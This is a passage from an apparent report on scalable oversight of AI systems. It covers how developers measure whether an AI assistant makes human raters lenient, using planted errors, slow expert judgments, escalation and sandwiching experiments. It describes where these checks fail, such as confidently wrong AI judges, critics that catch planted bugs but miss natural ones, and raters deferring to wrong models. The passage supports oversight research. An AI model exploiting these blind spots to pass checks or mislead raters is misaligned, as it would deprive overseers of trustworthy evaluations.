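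With hard-case leniency, the lean is zero up to the boundary between easy and hard cases and 10 in 100 beyond it. The easy cases therefore show no slope, and this method misses the lean just as the plain check does. Real deference might also jump at the point where raters can no longer verify what the assistant tells them.

The result also depends on whose difficulty the developers sort by. Kordi, Nayak and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Generalization Across Difficulty Levels*, estimated how hard questions are for language models from the results of thousands of models on six benchmarks. They used the Rasch model from educational testing, in which the probability that a model of ability θ answers a question of difficulty β correctly is

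1 / (1 + e^−(θ − β)).

They then compared β with measures based on human judgment or on features of the question, such as school grade, answer length and the number of reasoning steps. Most correlations were weak. The number of steps correlated with model difficulty at 0.49 in one set of mathematics problems and −0.08 in another. None of these measures was based on how people performed, which may be why Xu and colleagues, who did test people, found more overlap.

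For the editor, difficulty for raters and difficulty for a model both matter, because raters defer to the assistant on cases they find hard, and the assistant makes errors on cases that are hard for a model. The developers could sort the summaries by how often unassisted raters disagree, and separately by how often the assistant changes its recommendation when given the same request again.

### Slow judgments on a few hard cases

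A direct way to learn about hard cases is to give raters enough time to judge some of them properly. A rater with an afternoon and the technical appendix can often judge a summary that he couldn't judge in the usual time.

Under hard-case leniency, the assisted verdict alone is an acceptance in 15 hard cases in 100, and the slow unassisted verdict alone in 5. The combined share of disagreements is p = 0.20 and the difference is d = 0.10, so the sample size for 80% power is

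n = (1.96√0.20 + 0.84√0.19)² / 0.01 ≈ 155.

A sample of 155 judgments is a third of the sample needed for general leniency, because the lean is twice as large. If raters disagree at random twice as often on hard cases, 10 in 100 in each direction, the number rises to about 235. At three hours per summary, 155 slow judgments take 465 hours. The developers could spread them over several months, as long as the assistant doesn't change in the meantime.

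They should draw the 155 at random from the hard cases and interpret an alarm carefully, because the slow raters had far more time as well as no assistant. If raters who work alone at normal speed also overlook flaws buried in appendices, the test will show a lean towards acceptance even if the assistant is harmless. The editor's raters would still be accepting bad summaries, but removing the assistant wouldn't solve that. A third set of verdicts on the same summaries, unassisted and at normal speed, would separate the effect of the assistant from the effect of time.

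In *Calibrated Decision Rewards* (2026), an automated judge estimated the probability that an answer was correct, and these estimates served as rewards in training. The estimates were slightly too low on the full training set, but on hard problems they averaged 0.28 when only 17% of the answers were correct. Anyone who checked only the overall figures would have missed that the estimates were far too high on the problems that mattered most. The proposed remedy is to recalibrate the judge on about a hundred labelled hard answers, roughly the size of the editor's sample.

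### Partial judgments

Sometimes no single person can judge a case, even with plenty of time, because it draws on several fields. A cardiologist may not know what a patient has but can still rule out heart disease. *Towards Scalable Oversight via Partitioned Human Supervision* (Yin, Ishida and Sugiyama, 2025; ICLR 2026) shows how to estimate a model's accuracy from such answers.

The method applies to questions with K possible answers, exactly one of them correct, and requires a specialist for each answer. For every question, the organisers choose one specialist at random and ask whether the correct answer is the one in that specialist's field. If the specialist says yes, the correct answer is known; otherwise, one option is ruled out.

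Let q̂ be the share of ruled-out options that the model avoided. A correct model answer always avoids the ruled-out option. A wrong one is equally likely to be any of the K − 1 options that a specialist could have ruled out, so it avoids the chosen one with probability (K − 2)/(K − 1). If A is the model's true accuracy, the expected value of q̂ is therefore A + (1 − A)(K − 2)/(K − 1), and solving for A gives the estimator

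Â = (K − 1)q̂ − (K − 2).

With four options, a model that avoids the ruled-out one 90% of the time has an estimated accuracy of 3 × 0.9 − 2 = 70%.

Ruling out one option gives less information than naming the correct one. For a model with accuracy A on questions with K options, matching the precision of one ordinary label takes 1 + (K − 2)/A ruling-out labels. That is about 4 for this model, but 71 for a model with 20% accuracy on questions with sixteen options. In experiments on four-option medical exam questions, 300 ruling-out labels gave an average estimate of 92.7%, equal to the accuracy on the full dataset. The standard deviation was 2.7 points, compared with 1.5 for 300 ordinary labels. On a small set of financial reports from sixteen industries, ordinary labels gave an accuracy estimate of 19%, while ruling-out labels gave 11% with a standard deviation of more than 16 points.

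Combining both kinds of label, with more weight on the more precise estimate, usually worked better. On one mathematics benchmark, where the reference was 44.2%, the combined estimate was 44.9% and the estimate from ordinary labels alone was 47.6%. Yin and colleagues also used ruling-out labels to guide an automatic search for better AI agents, which then outperformed hand-designed ones on three benchmarks. However, they generated all the ruling-out labels from known answers, so how reliably real specialists would rule options out is still untested.

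The editor can't use the method directly, because with only two verdicts, ruling out one settles the other. She could instead ask which of four kinds of flaw a summary has, if any, and find a specialist for each kind. But no specialist covers "no flaw", the option a lenient rater wrongly chooses. If each bad summary has one kind of flaw, only one of the four specialists can detect that it was wrongly accepted, so a randomly chosen specialist would find about 2.5 of the 10 wrong acceptances in every 100 hard summaries.

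Splitting a question into parts can also leave out what the original question was meant to find out. Xu and colleagues had GPT-5-mini break each question into smaller ones and gave people those it was unsure of. Accuracy rose by 25 points on questions about long texts, fell by 41.7 points on graduate-level science questions, and did not change on three tests of whether an AI was being deceptive. Each figure is based on a small number of questions. In the deception tests, the model had divided the conversations by topic, such as gardening advice, so nobody had to consider whether the AI was behaving suspiciously. Shi and colleagues consider it an open problem which tasks people can usefully break down and how to preserve the evaluation's purpose when they do.

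### Training on easy cases only

Developers might also avoid the need for human verdicts on hard cases by training models on easy cases, where human feedback is reliable, and relying on them to apply what they learned to hard ones, which researchers call *easy-to-hard generalization*. Early results were encouraging. As Kordi and colleagues recount, Hase and colleagues reported in 2024 that models trained on easy data did almost as well on hard questions as models trained on hard data. Sun and colleagues found the same year that reward models could generalize to harder problems even where models fine-tuned on easy answers did not.

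Kordi and colleagues used a finer measure of difficulty and found much less transfer between easy and hard questions. They divided each of six datasets into ten levels, trained models on one level at a time, and tested them on the other nine. The gains shrank as the gap between training and test levels widened, and models sometimes did worse than before training. On one broad knowledge test, a model trained on the easiest tenth of the questions improved on other easy ones but did badly on the harder half.

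*Can Large Language Models Generalize Procedures Across Representations?* (2026) reports better results on problems about graphs (networks of points and connections). Training on small graphs improved performance on larger ones with every method except plain supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns to imitate correct answers. Reinforcement learning worked best. Kordi and colleagues used only supervised fine-tuning, which may explain part of the disappointing result. But the graph results may not carry over to summaries, because a larger graph needs more steps of the same procedure, while a hard summary may need knowledge that no easy one requires.

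Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026), in *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, tested what happens when a method can detect some other feature of a text more easily than its truth. One method trained a simple classifier on a model's internal activations, using statements that compare two numbers, and then applied it to harder material. Others used no labels. When the text mentioned that a character agreed with one of two mathematical solutions, most methods lost more than 10 points of accuracy. When the task was to judge whether political statements were factually correct, nearly all of them sorted the statements by political leaning instead. On a mixture of mathematics and political opinions, which have no correct answer, the methods were about as confident on the opinions as on the mathematics.

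For the editor, length could have the same effect as political leaning. Length is easy to see and often goes with completeness, so a model that learned from easy summaries might rate hard ones by their length instead of by her standard. Canavan and colleagues did not test methods that retrain the whole model, which might do better. They warn that without correct labels for the hard cases, such a failure can go unnoticed until it causes serious damage.

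### Escalating the doubtful cases

If slow judgments are expensive, the developers might reserve them for cases where the faster verdict is uncertain. *JEV-as-a-Judge* (Li, Miao and colleagues, 2026) tested this rule with two AI judges. JEV, a cheap judge, returns a verdict and its probability without an explanation. If the probability is below a threshold, GPT-6 judges the case independently.

With the threshold fixed in advance at 0.9, JEV passed 31% of 1,610 pairs of answers to GPT-6, including 85% of the pairs that JEV judged wrongly. The combination chose the better answer 93.4% of the time, compared with 92.5% for GPT-6 alone, at 41% of the cost. On two new and harder sets of questions, Li and colleagues chose each threshold using 100 labelled pairs. The combination matched GPT-6's accuracy of 90.2%, but JEV had to pass 74% of the pairs to GPT-6.

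The rule can't correct errors that JEV makes with high confidence. When its confidence was at least 0.9, JEV was wrong in 1.5% of cases where the better answer was more elaborate and 7.9% of cases where the worse answer was more elaborate. On 200 general responses with no reference text to check against, JEV's verdicts matched the human labels only 53.5% of the time, though its average confidence was 0.91. On those responses, its confidence was no better than chance at separating right verdicts from wrong ones.

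Handing cases to people may bring smaller gains. When Xu and colleagues used confidence to choose between GPT-5-mini's answer and unassisted people's answer, accuracy rose only from 68.9% to 69.3%. People were right and the model wrong on only 8.9% of questions, and confidence did not identify those questions well. Shi and colleagues point out that standard rules for handing cases to people treat human competence as fixed, although it changes with practice and with the help people receive.

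For the editor, escalating doubtful verdicts would catch leniency on hard cases only if raters or the assistant were unsure when they wrongly accepted a summary, and AI advice tends to make people more confident. The developers should therefore send a random share of the confident verdicts for slow review too. If they review one in five doubtful verdicts and one in fifty confident ones, they can estimate the total number of errors by counting each error found in the doubtful group as five and each error found in the confident group as fifty.

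### Cases without a reliable verdict

All of these extensions assume that someone can eventually reach a sound unassisted judgment, at least on part of a case. Bowkis and colleagues argue that this isn't possible for some research tasks, which they call *hard-to-supervise fuzzy tasks*. These tasks lack clear criteria, and human judgment on them is systematically flawed. Their main example is using AI agents to research whether the next generation of AI is safe. This research requires judging how much an experiment on a small model reveals about a much more capable one. Experts disagree about such questions, and more time may not settle them.

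Breaking the task into parts helps only if people can judge the parts better than the whole, and some parts will be just as hard to judge. People must also combine their judgments of the parts correctly. Suppose ten studies each suggest that a model is safe. Together they are strong evidence if they are independent, but they may provide little more evidence than one study if they all rest on the same mistaken assumption. A reviewer could therefore judge every study correctly and still be far too confident in the conclusion.

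Bowkis and colleagues see the same difficulty in training on easier substitutes, since nobody can confirm that the skill carries over to the real task unless they can evaluate that task. They propose, among other things, using research projects that finished after a model's training data ends, so that people know the outcomes but the model wasn't trained on them. This provides a reference for some fuzzy judgments, but only on questions that later work answered.

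## Planting known errors

A checker who changes 12% to 21% in a sound summary knows that the summary now contains a mistake, even if the figure comes from a technical appendix that no rater could check in the usual time. Planting errors therefore gives developers known answers to compare against in hard cases, where unassisted verdicts are unreliable. Developers can plant an error in the output that raters judge or in the advice that the assistant gives the raters.

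### Flaws in the output

In his 2023 talk on supervising hard tasks, Leike described the method as a randomised controlled trial with perturbed answers. He credited the idea to his colleague William Saunders and told the audience it was the one thing to remember from the talk.

The trial starts with a real request and a real answer, to which a person or a model adds a flaw. Repairing a flaw would also produce a pair in which the better answer is known, but adding one is usually easier. The developers randomly assign raters to work with or without the assistant. They show each rater either the original or the flawed version, but not both, since comparing them would reveal the flaw. Each rater decides whether the answer is flawed and, ideally, says where.

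In the editor's case, the assistant should receive the altered summary like any other and write its usual critique and recommendation. The trial then measures the assistant and the rater together. If the assistant overlooks the false figure and recommends acceptance, the rater is in the same position as when the assistant misses a natural error.

The main result is the *catch rate*, the share of planted flaws that raters find. It means little without the false-alarm rate, because a rater who rejects everything catches every flaw. The developers can estimate the false-alarm rate from how often raters reject the original versions. This estimate is imperfect because some of those rejections will be correct. As Leike pointed out in 2024, nobody knows how good the original was, only that the altered version is most likely worse. With both rates, the developers can calculate d′ and c as in a spot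 check, without first establishing which of the month's summaries are good.

Suppose raters working alone catch 60% of planted flaws, and the developers want to know whether the assistant has lowered this to 45%. Separate groups of raters judge different flaws, so the calculation compares two independent proportions. For 80% power at the usual 5% threshold, each group needs

n = (1.96√(2p̄(1 − p̄)) + 0.84√(p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)))² / (p₁ − p₂)²

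planted errors, where p₁ and p₂ are the two catch rates and p̄ is their average. With 0.60 and 0.45, this is (1.384 + 0.587)² / 0.0225, or about 173 in each group. A drop half as large, from 60% to 52.5%, would take about 685. The developers also need originals to measure false alarms, so the full trial is at least twice as large if they use as many originals as flawed versions.

If a third of the summaries were bad, general leniency would lower the catch rate by roughly 15 points, since the assistant would lead raters to wrongly accept 500 of about 3,300 bad summaries a month. Hard-case leniency is easier to detect with planted errors, provided the developers plant them in hard summaries. If a third of the 2,000 hard summaries are bad, the 200 wrong acceptances are 30% of the bad ones, and developers need only about 39 planted errors in each group to tell a catch rate of 50% from one of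 20%. Both calculations assume that the assistant makes raters as lenient towards planted errors as towards natural ones.

### False advice

The developers can also leave the summary unchanged and falsify the assistant's recommendation. They choose summaries whose correct verdict they know, reverse the recommendation on some of them, and add a plausible rationale in the assistant's usual style. They then mix the falsified recommendations in with ordinary ones. A rater catches an error by disagreeing with false advice and raises a false alarm by disagreeing with correct advice. Afterwards the developers must remove the verdicts on falsified cases from the training data, or the test itself will add drift.

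If raters give a verdict before they see the advice, the developers can also measure over-reliance directly. *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) distinguishes four outcomes when the first verdict and the advice differ:

| First verdict | Advice | Rater keeps the verdict | Rater changes it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Wrong | Correct self-reliance | Over-reliance |
| Wrong | Right | Incorrect self-reliance | Correct reliance on AI |

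When the rater's first verdict matches the advice, the outcome doesn't count, because nobody can tell whether the rater relied on the advice or would have kept the same verdict anyway.

Drift depends on both how easily raters are misled and how often the assistant is wrong, and false advice measures only the first. For example, if the assistant wrongly recommends accepting 20 in 100 hard summaries that raters would otherwise reject, and raters follow half of those recommendations, hard-case leniency is 10 in 100. If raters are just as easily misled but the assistant is wrong on only 2 in 100, the drift is 1 in 100. A perturbed-answer trial measures the combined effect of both factors, at least for the flaws it contains.

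Raters may be easily misled. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026) had people answer questions about science, logic and probability, then discuss five of them with a language model for up to five minutes each. Depending on the group, the model had argued for the correct answer in all, half or none of the earlier conversations. When participants learned the correct answer after each conversation, they followed the consistently right model 67% of the time and the consistently wrong one 21% of the time. Without that feedback, they followed the consistently right model 38% of the time and the consistently wrong one 48% of the time.

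Like the people without feedback, the editor's raters aren't told which of their verdicts were right. Planted errors could provide this feedback if the developers revealed each one after the verdict. But raters who know about the planting may start hunting for planted errors, and their catch rate would no longer reflect how they perform in ordinary work. The developers could reveal the errors to most raters and keep a smaller group uninformed for measurement.

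### Trials on summaries and code

*Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators* (Saunders, Yeh and colleagues, 2022) reports an early trial with planted flaws. Raters looked for flaws in summaries that covered one aspect of a longer text, such as a story's setting. A model wrote some of the summaries and people wrote the others. The people who wrote the honest summaries also wrote deliberately misleading ones, each with a flaw meant to be hard to find. Half the raters worked alone. The others saw eight model-written critiques and could adopt any of them with a click.

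Raters working alone criticised 54% of the model's summaries and gave an average rating of 5.6 out of 7. Raters with the critiques criticised 78% and gave an average of 4.9. These figures alone don't show that the critiques made raters more accurate. The assisted raters might have become stricter, or accepted poor criticisms because a model had suggested them. Saunders and colleagues raised the second possibility.

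The misleading summaries helped to show whether assisted raters were finding more real flaws or only complaining more, because their writers had recorded the flaw they intended. Unassisted raters found it 27% of the time and assisted raters 45%. Each figure has a standard error of 5 points, so the 18-point difference is about two and a half times its own standard error. The writers also judged whether the raters' other criticisms were valid. They approved 73% of those made without assistance and 71% of those made with it, while the number of valid criticisms per summary rose from 0.62 to 0.96. If raters had only become readier to complain, the valid share should have fallen by more than 2 points.

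So assistance probably helped raters notice flaws, at least in the misleading summaries. The model's own summaries had no intended flaw to check against, so it is unclear how much of the rise from 54% to 78% came from better discernment. The task was also fairly easy. OpenAI's *AI-written critiques help humans notice flaws* (2022) estimates that a person needs about ten minutes to evaluate such a summary.

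Two years later, McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024), in *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, applied the method to code. They paid contractors to insert subtle bugs into programs that ChatGPT had written and to describe each bug as if they had found it in a code review. The contractors had access to an AI critic and were asked to make sure that it missed the bug in at least one of three attempts. Most of the training data for a new critic, CriticGPT, came from this procedure, and the researchers tested the new critic on further inserted bugs.

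CriticGPT and ordinary ChatGPT both caught substantially more inserted bugs than the contractors did, although the contractors had a median of five years' experience with the programming language and spent about 50 minutes on each review. Contractors who started from CriticGPT's critique wrote more complete reviews than those who worked alone, and reported fewer imaginary bugs than CriticGPT did alone. Their reviews still included some imaginary bugs, and OpenAI's *Finding GPT‑4's mistakes with GPT‑4* (2024) reports that trainers sometimes made labelling mistakes after seeing such bugs.

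It is less certain that finding more bugs leads to better verdicts. In a separate experiment, contractors had 20 minutes to look at two solutions to a difficult programming problem and pick the one that had passed its tests. Critiques did not significantly improve their accuracy, and Leike summed up the result as "maybe". McAleese and colleagues suspect that the comparison was lopsided, because they had sampled many solutions to find pairs that were hard for people to tell apart, while the critic had only one attempt at each.

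McAleese and colleagues also ran CriticGPT on answers that a first rater had called flawless. Where it reported a problem, a person who saw the critique lowered the rating substantially in 24% of cases. Without critiques, a second rater gave a similarly poor rating to only 6% of flawless answers. As with the 78% and 54% for summaries, the difference could reflect better discernment or a stricter standard, and there was no planted flaw here to show which. The 24% also covers only answers in which CriticGPT reported a problem.

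### Experts and a mistaken AI judge

Dong, Lin and Lee (2026), in *EduPanel*, planted errors in the advice instead of the output. EduPanel is an AI system that scores teaching videos from 1 to 5 on ten qualities, such as factual accuracy, the use of examples and suitability for a particular learner. Twelve experts with teaching experience first scored twelve videos without seeing the AI's scores. They then saw its score and rationale for each quality in each video (120 in all), rated their agreement on a five-point scale, and could revise their own score. Dong and colleagues told the experts that the AI could be wrong, but not that any of its scores had been falsified.

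Dong and colleagues falsified 34 scores, each by at least two points. They then removed eight because the experts had no clear consensus or because spotting the error required knowledge from outside the video. Among the 26 planted errors that remained, 9 scores were too high and 17 were too low. For comparison, they used 80 genuine AI scores within a point of the reference.

The experts' average agreement was 2.73 with planted errors and 3.85 with correct scores. The AUC was 0.77, meaning that a randomly chosen planted error had a 77% chance of getting less agreement than a randomly chosen correct score, with ties counted as half. Guessing would give an AUC of 0.5, and perfect separation would give 1. If agreement of 2 or lower counts as a catch, the experts caught 44% of the planted errors and wrongly flagged 10% of the correct scores.

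| Planted error | Caught |
|---|---|
| Too much praise | 51% |
| Too much criticism | 40% |
| Wrong by 2 points | 29% |
| Wrong by 3 points | 41% |
| Wrong by 4 points | 55% |

Even when the AI gave the lowest score on a five-point scale in place of the highest, or the reverse, nearly half of the experts' responses did not clearly object. A false-alarm rate of 10% can also mean that most objections are unjustified when the AI is rarely wrong. Suppose the editor's assistant gives a wrong recommendation on 5 summaries in 100, and her raters perform like these experts. In 1,000 summaries, they would object to 22 of the 50 wrong recommendations and 95 of the 950 right ones, so only about one objection in five would be justified.

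The experts rarely changed their own scores. They revised 21% of their ratings when the AI's score was a planted error and 17% when it was correct. Dong and colleagues conclude that experts often recognised a bad score without revising theirs. For planted errors that is not necessarily a failure, because an expert who notices that the AI's score is wrong has no reason to abandon a sound score of her own. The 17% is more informative, because the experts' first scores were off by 0.87 points on average and they still kept most of them when the AI's score was correct.

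*From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* uses a definition of appropriate reliance that requires people to tell correct advice from incorrect advice and then act on the difference. The experts were moderately good at telling the two apart but seldom acted on it. This also limits what a veto can achieve, if people notice an error but leave their verdict unchanged. The experts answered alone before seeing the advice, as raters do in some spot checks, and may have been reluctant to reverse themselves. Raters who see the recommendation immediately may therefore follow false advice more often.

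Assistance still seemed to help on the 86 unaltered scores, where the experts' average error fell from 0.87 to 0.73. But a single adjudicator had set the reference after reading the AI's comments, which favours anyone who agrees with the AI. Measured against the experts' own blind scores, combined in four different ways, the error fell by 0.05 to 0.10. The study also had no control group that rescored the videos without the AI, so practice may explain some of the improvement. The AUC hardly changed with the choice of reference, but it is based on 26 errors in twelve videos. Twelve experts judging the same error give much less information than twelve different errors would.

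### Whether planted errors resemble natural ones

The editor could learn little from a catch rate of 44% if her assistant's real mistakes differed in kind from the planted ones. In EduPanel, the screening kept only errors that a viewer could verify from the video. All twelve experts missed one of the natural errors, in which a biology video placed the copying of DNA in the wrong phase of cell division. They accepted the explanation as essentially correct in the blind round, though one remarked that they lacked the knowledge to judge it. The AI did flag the error. If the AI had made such a mistake itself, the experts would probably have missed that too, so the 44% may be too high for errors that take specialist knowledge to spot. The experts may also have been unusually watchful, because more than a quarter of the scores they saw were false.

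In code, by contrast, McAleese and colleagues found that inserted bugs were more severe and harder to spot than bugs raters had found in ordinary ChatGPT answers. However, the comparison could not include natural bugs that nobody had found. OpenAI adds that its work dealt with errors a reviewer can point to in one place, while real mistakes may be spread over many parts of an answer.

A mismatch between planted and natural errors does more damage when developers also train the assistant on planted errors. Before McAleese and colleagues added a search for longer critiques, CriticGPT had learned to leave out many types of error that were rare among the inserted bugs. Relative to ChatGPT, it did better on inserted bugs than on natural ones. An assistant trained this way could pass every planted-error trial while overlooking the natural flaws that raters most need help with.

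One remedy is to have models plant the errors, since the planted flaws may then look more like those models make by accident. *Tampered ML* (Ebadian, Alamdari and colleagues, 2026) used an automated system to add a methodological flaw to each of 1,858 descriptions of experiments from published machine-learning papers, typically by changing about 2% of a text of roughly 1,050 words. Automatic checks discarded a flaw if it didn't change the experiment, if a reader couldn't detect it from the text, or if clumsy wording gave it away. Human validators then judged a sample, and the paper estimates from their judgments that 86% of the items are valid. A judge who disagrees with the answer key on the other 14% may well be right, so measuring a catch rate on such a set also requires a human check of the planted errors.

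In 2023 a member of Leike's audience raised a different worry, that a judge might recognise a passage as altered without understanding what is wrong with it. Leike agreed that removing such giveaways could be difficult. He was particularly concerned about an assistant from the same family as the model that planted the flaw, because it might recognise the kind of text a model writes when asked to insert a mistake, which would not help it find natural errors.

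McAleese and colleagues checked for obvious signs of tampering by training models to tell altered code from unaltered code. Small models did poorly, so the signs can't have been trivial, but larger models did steadily better. The larger models may have found subtler signs, or they may have understood the bugs. In the 10% of cases where the largest model was most confidently wrong, critics still caught the inserted bug about 54% of the time, so they were not relying only on the same clues. The editor's developers could run a more direct control by making harmless edits to some summaries, such as replacing a correct figure with an equally correct one. If raters reject these more often than untouched summaries, the raters or the assistant are reacting to the editing.

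These objections apply more to the catch rate itself than to the difference in catch rate between raters with and without the assistant. If planted flaws are too easy, they are too easy for both groups. The difference becomes misleading when the assistant is especially good or bad at catching planted flaws, so developers should plant kinds of flaws that they did not use to train it.

### Right verdicts for the wrong reason

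A rater can reject a flawed summary without noticing the flaw. He may dislike its tone, or the assistant may have invented a different problem. A trial that counts only verdicts would credit him with catching the error, although he would misjudge the next summary if he evaluated it the same way.

*FindTheFlaws* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2026) tested separately whether AI models could tell that an answer was flawed and whether they could name the error. It used long answers in medicine, mathematics, science, programming and other fields, with experts' notes on what was wrong in the flawed ones. On difficult science questions, GPT-4o was about as good as Claude Opus 4 at telling correct solutions from flawed ones but worse at naming the error. A clinician named the true error in only 34% of the flawed medical answers, while the best model named it in 80%.

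The hardest arguments were those that reached the right verdict about a computer program for the wrong reason. The best model identified the flaw in 40% of cases and the human experts in 26%, though the experts often disagreed with each other about these arguments. An assistant's critique may well have the same problem, correctly recommending rejection but citing a fault that isn't there. Raters have little reason to look closely at a critique whose conclusion seems right.

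Ebadian and colleagues found the problem less serious in their own experiments. Each model saw a pair of experiments in both orders and had to choose the sound one each time. They examined the cases where a model chose correctly in only one order, since a preference for the first option could produce that result by luck. A separate AI judge compared the model's reasoning with the description of the planted flaw. The more capable models had identified the flaw in over 86% of these cases, and a weaker one in about 76%. But both the models and the judge were AI systems, and the models could compare two nearly identical texts, which makes the flaw much easier to find than it is for a rater with a single summary.

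The editor's raters should therefore mark the faulty passage and say what is wrong with it, and the developers should count a catch only if the rater's answer matches the planted flaw. Saunders and colleagues used this stricter count for their 27% and 45% figures. It takes more work, and a rater who rejects a summary because of a genuine flaw that nobody planted gets no credit. The developers can record such cases separately, as Saunders and colleagues did with criticisms that were valid but new.

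### Errors that everyone must agree on

Planting works only if everyone agrees that the planted item is an error. Otherwise the checker has no known answer to compare verdicts with. Dong and colleagues discarded false scores where the experts had no clear consensus for this reason. A wrong figure or a reversed conclusion is also a more natural choice to plant than a debatable emphasis.

Planted factual errors will not reveal a drift in raters' standards, however many are used, because raters reject a false figure as reliably with the assistant as without it. If some of the planted flaws are omissions, the results may even improve as the drift gets worse, because raters who have come to value completeness will catch more missing passages. The trial on summaries shows how this could happen. Most of the model's critiques concerned missing content, and the number of such criticisms rose more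 than any other.

The editor could have a checker pad some good summaries and see whether raters reject them. But padding is an error only by her standard, so she would have to decide herself that the padded summaries should be rejected. As with a spot check, she would also have to guess that length was the problem. If the assistant had instead taught her raters to prefer cautious wording, or to put financial results before staffing, padded summaries would not reveal this bias.

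## Comparing assisted non-experts with experts (sandwiching)

Planted errors cover only the flaws that a checker thought of. To learn how assisted raters handle the mistakes a model actually makes, developers need people who can judge its ordinary output better than the raters can. Such experts exist for many tasks, but there are too few of them to rate everything. In *sandwiching*, non-experts do the work with a model's help, and experts judge only the results at the end.

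### A model between two groups of people

Ajeya Cotra, then at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, proposed sandwiching in 2021. She pointed out that GPT-3 had been trained on far more medical text than the people who answer health questions on internet forums had read, yet its advice resembled theirs because it had learned to imitate such text. Cotra asked how people with less medical knowledge than the model could get its best advice and know when they had it. The model is sandwiched between these people and doctors, who know more about medicine and could tell them whether they had succeeded.

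In Cotra's recipe, developers first train the model with feedback from experts, which shows how well it can do under good supervision. They then try to reach the same standard with only non-experts. For example, programmers might train a model to write short functions, and people who cannot program would then have to match the result. They may train other models to help, split the work into smaller pieces, or have the model explain itself in simpler terms.

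Bowman, Hyun and colleagues (2022), in *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models*, describe the procedure as two nested loops. In the inner loop, non-experts work on the model until they are convinced that it performs the task well. They may not consult experts or use anything experts have written. After they stop, experts review the model's behaviour and compare it with that of a model trained under their own careful supervision. In the outer loop, researchers revise the method of supervision and repeat the inner loop until they can say whether any method of that kind works, how often it fails and how harmful its failures are likely to be. The researchers want a method that non-experts can apply correctly on the first attempt, without expert correction. The experiment has to test whether the non-experts' conviction is justified, because in real use it would be the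 only sign that the model was ready.

In the editor's case, the raters are the non-experts. The experts are people who have read a report in full and know enough to follow its appendices.

### What a task must offer

Suppose a model with the full text of some scientific papers answers questions about them, and the people who rate its answers see only the abstracts. The model can give better answers than the raters could find on their own. Other people read the whole papers and score the answers afterwards. Without these trustworthy scores, nobody could tell whether the raters had succeeded.

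There also has to be room for improvement. Simple methods, such as training the model on the raters' verdicts, must fall well short of what the full readers would accept, and this must be because the raters reward wrong answers, not because the model is too weak. Finally, the researchers need a plausible idea for doing better, such as training a second model to find the passage that best supports an answer and showing raters that passage.

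This example is weak on room for improvement. A larger model would probably give better answers even if the feedback stayed as poor, and an experiment that a larger model can pass without better feedback measures ability more than supervision. The handicap is also artificial, because raters who have never seen page 12 know they haven't seen it, while raters who misunderstand its statistics may be sure they are right. Raters who lack specialist knowledge are closer to the editor's raters on hard cases, but the researchers must then find specialists to do the scoring.

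### The first experiment

Bowman and colleagues wanted to show that suitable tasks existed. They simplified the design by letting participants talk to the model but not train it, and by using existing answer keys instead of experts.

They used two tasks, MMLU and QuALITY. MMLU consists of multiple-choice exam questions, many of which require specialist knowledge. QuALITY has questions about short stories of roughly 5,000 words. The stories take 15 to 30 minutes to read, but participants had only five minutes per question. Two groups of five people, one for each task, answered 100 questions with the help of a chat model and then another 100 without it.

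In each group, one person scored far higher without assistance than the others did (84% against an average of 57% on MMLU, and 89% against 49% on QuALITY). Bowman and colleagues excluded these two people because they also beat the model, which meant the model was not sandwiched between them and the experts. The researchers acknowledge that excluding them makes it harder to observe cases in which assistance fails to help.

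| | MMLU | QuALITY |
|---|---|---|
| Participants alone | 57% | 49% |
| Model alone, best method | 66% | 67% |
| Participants with the model | 75% | 77% |
| Reference | 90% (experts, estimated) | 94% (readers without a time limit) |

Participants with the model scored about 10 points higher than the model's best result alone. A common way to express such results is the share of the performance gap that assistance recovers:

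(assisted − unassisted) / (expert − unassisted).

This comes to 55% on MMLU and 63% on QuALITY, although the expert figure for MMLU is only a guess at what a committee of specialists would score.

Participants' average confidence rose from 54% to 80% on MMLU and from 38% to 75% on QuALITY. Bowman and colleagues combined the participants' answers in a vote weighted by confidence. When the vote reached 99% confidence, the highest possible, the answer was right only 81% of the time on MMLU and 88% on QuALITY. Participants sometimes accepted a false claim because it sounded plausible and they could not check it.

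The experiment also left out the decision to stop. Participants saw the correct answer after every question, so they could learn which ways of questioning the model worked.

### Answering what they knew and deferring on the rest

Bowman's participants said they cross-examined the model by asking for individual facts before asking for an answer, and by clearing the conversation to see whether the model would contradict itself. In *Confirmation bias*, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025) re-examined the data to see whether these techniques had helped.

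On MMLU, participants averaged 4.5 turns in conversations that ended in a right answer and 5.6 in those that ended in a wrong one. In a repeat of the experiment, the averages were 3.6 and 5.8. Participants were also less likely to be right if they had cleared the conversation. Recchia and colleagues suggest a simpler explanation for the gains: people answered the questions they knew and accepted the model's answers to the others.

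A rough calculation shows that this could be enough. Let k be the share of MMLU questions that a participant knows. If he guesses among four options on the rest, he scores k + (1 − k)/4, and a score of 57% gives k ≈ 0.43. The model, asked directly, was also right 57% of the time. If he accepts its answer whenever he doesn't know, the two together should score

0.43 + 0.57 × 0.57 ≈ 0.75,

which is what the participants achieved. The calculation is generous to deference, because it assumes that the model does as well on questions people don't know as on those they do. Long conversations may also have been a sign of hard questions, so the turn counts don't prove that questioning was useless.

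On QuALITY, the same calculation gives 72%, less than the 77% that participants scored, and the number of turns was unrelated to accuracy. Participants could check the model by asking for a quotation and looking it up in the story, which they could not do with the exam questions.

If deference explains the MMLU result, the benefit will disappear as models improve, because the person adds nothing once the model knows everything they know. For the editor, raters would correct the assistant on easy summaries and follow it on hard ones, as in hard-case leniency.

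### Two attempts to improve on deference

Recchia and colleagues then ran two studies with two-option questions that few participants could answer from memory. The questions covered contract law, the law of evidence, medicine and Lojban, an invented language with a strict grammar. Participants knew that the model was usually but not always right.

In the first study, 192 people answered one question from each field, first alone and then after a conversation with GPT-3.5. Their instructions recommended the strategies that Bowman's participants had found useful. The researchers picked the questions so that the model's own answer was right on three of the four. Half the participants also read model-written arguments for both options before the conversation.

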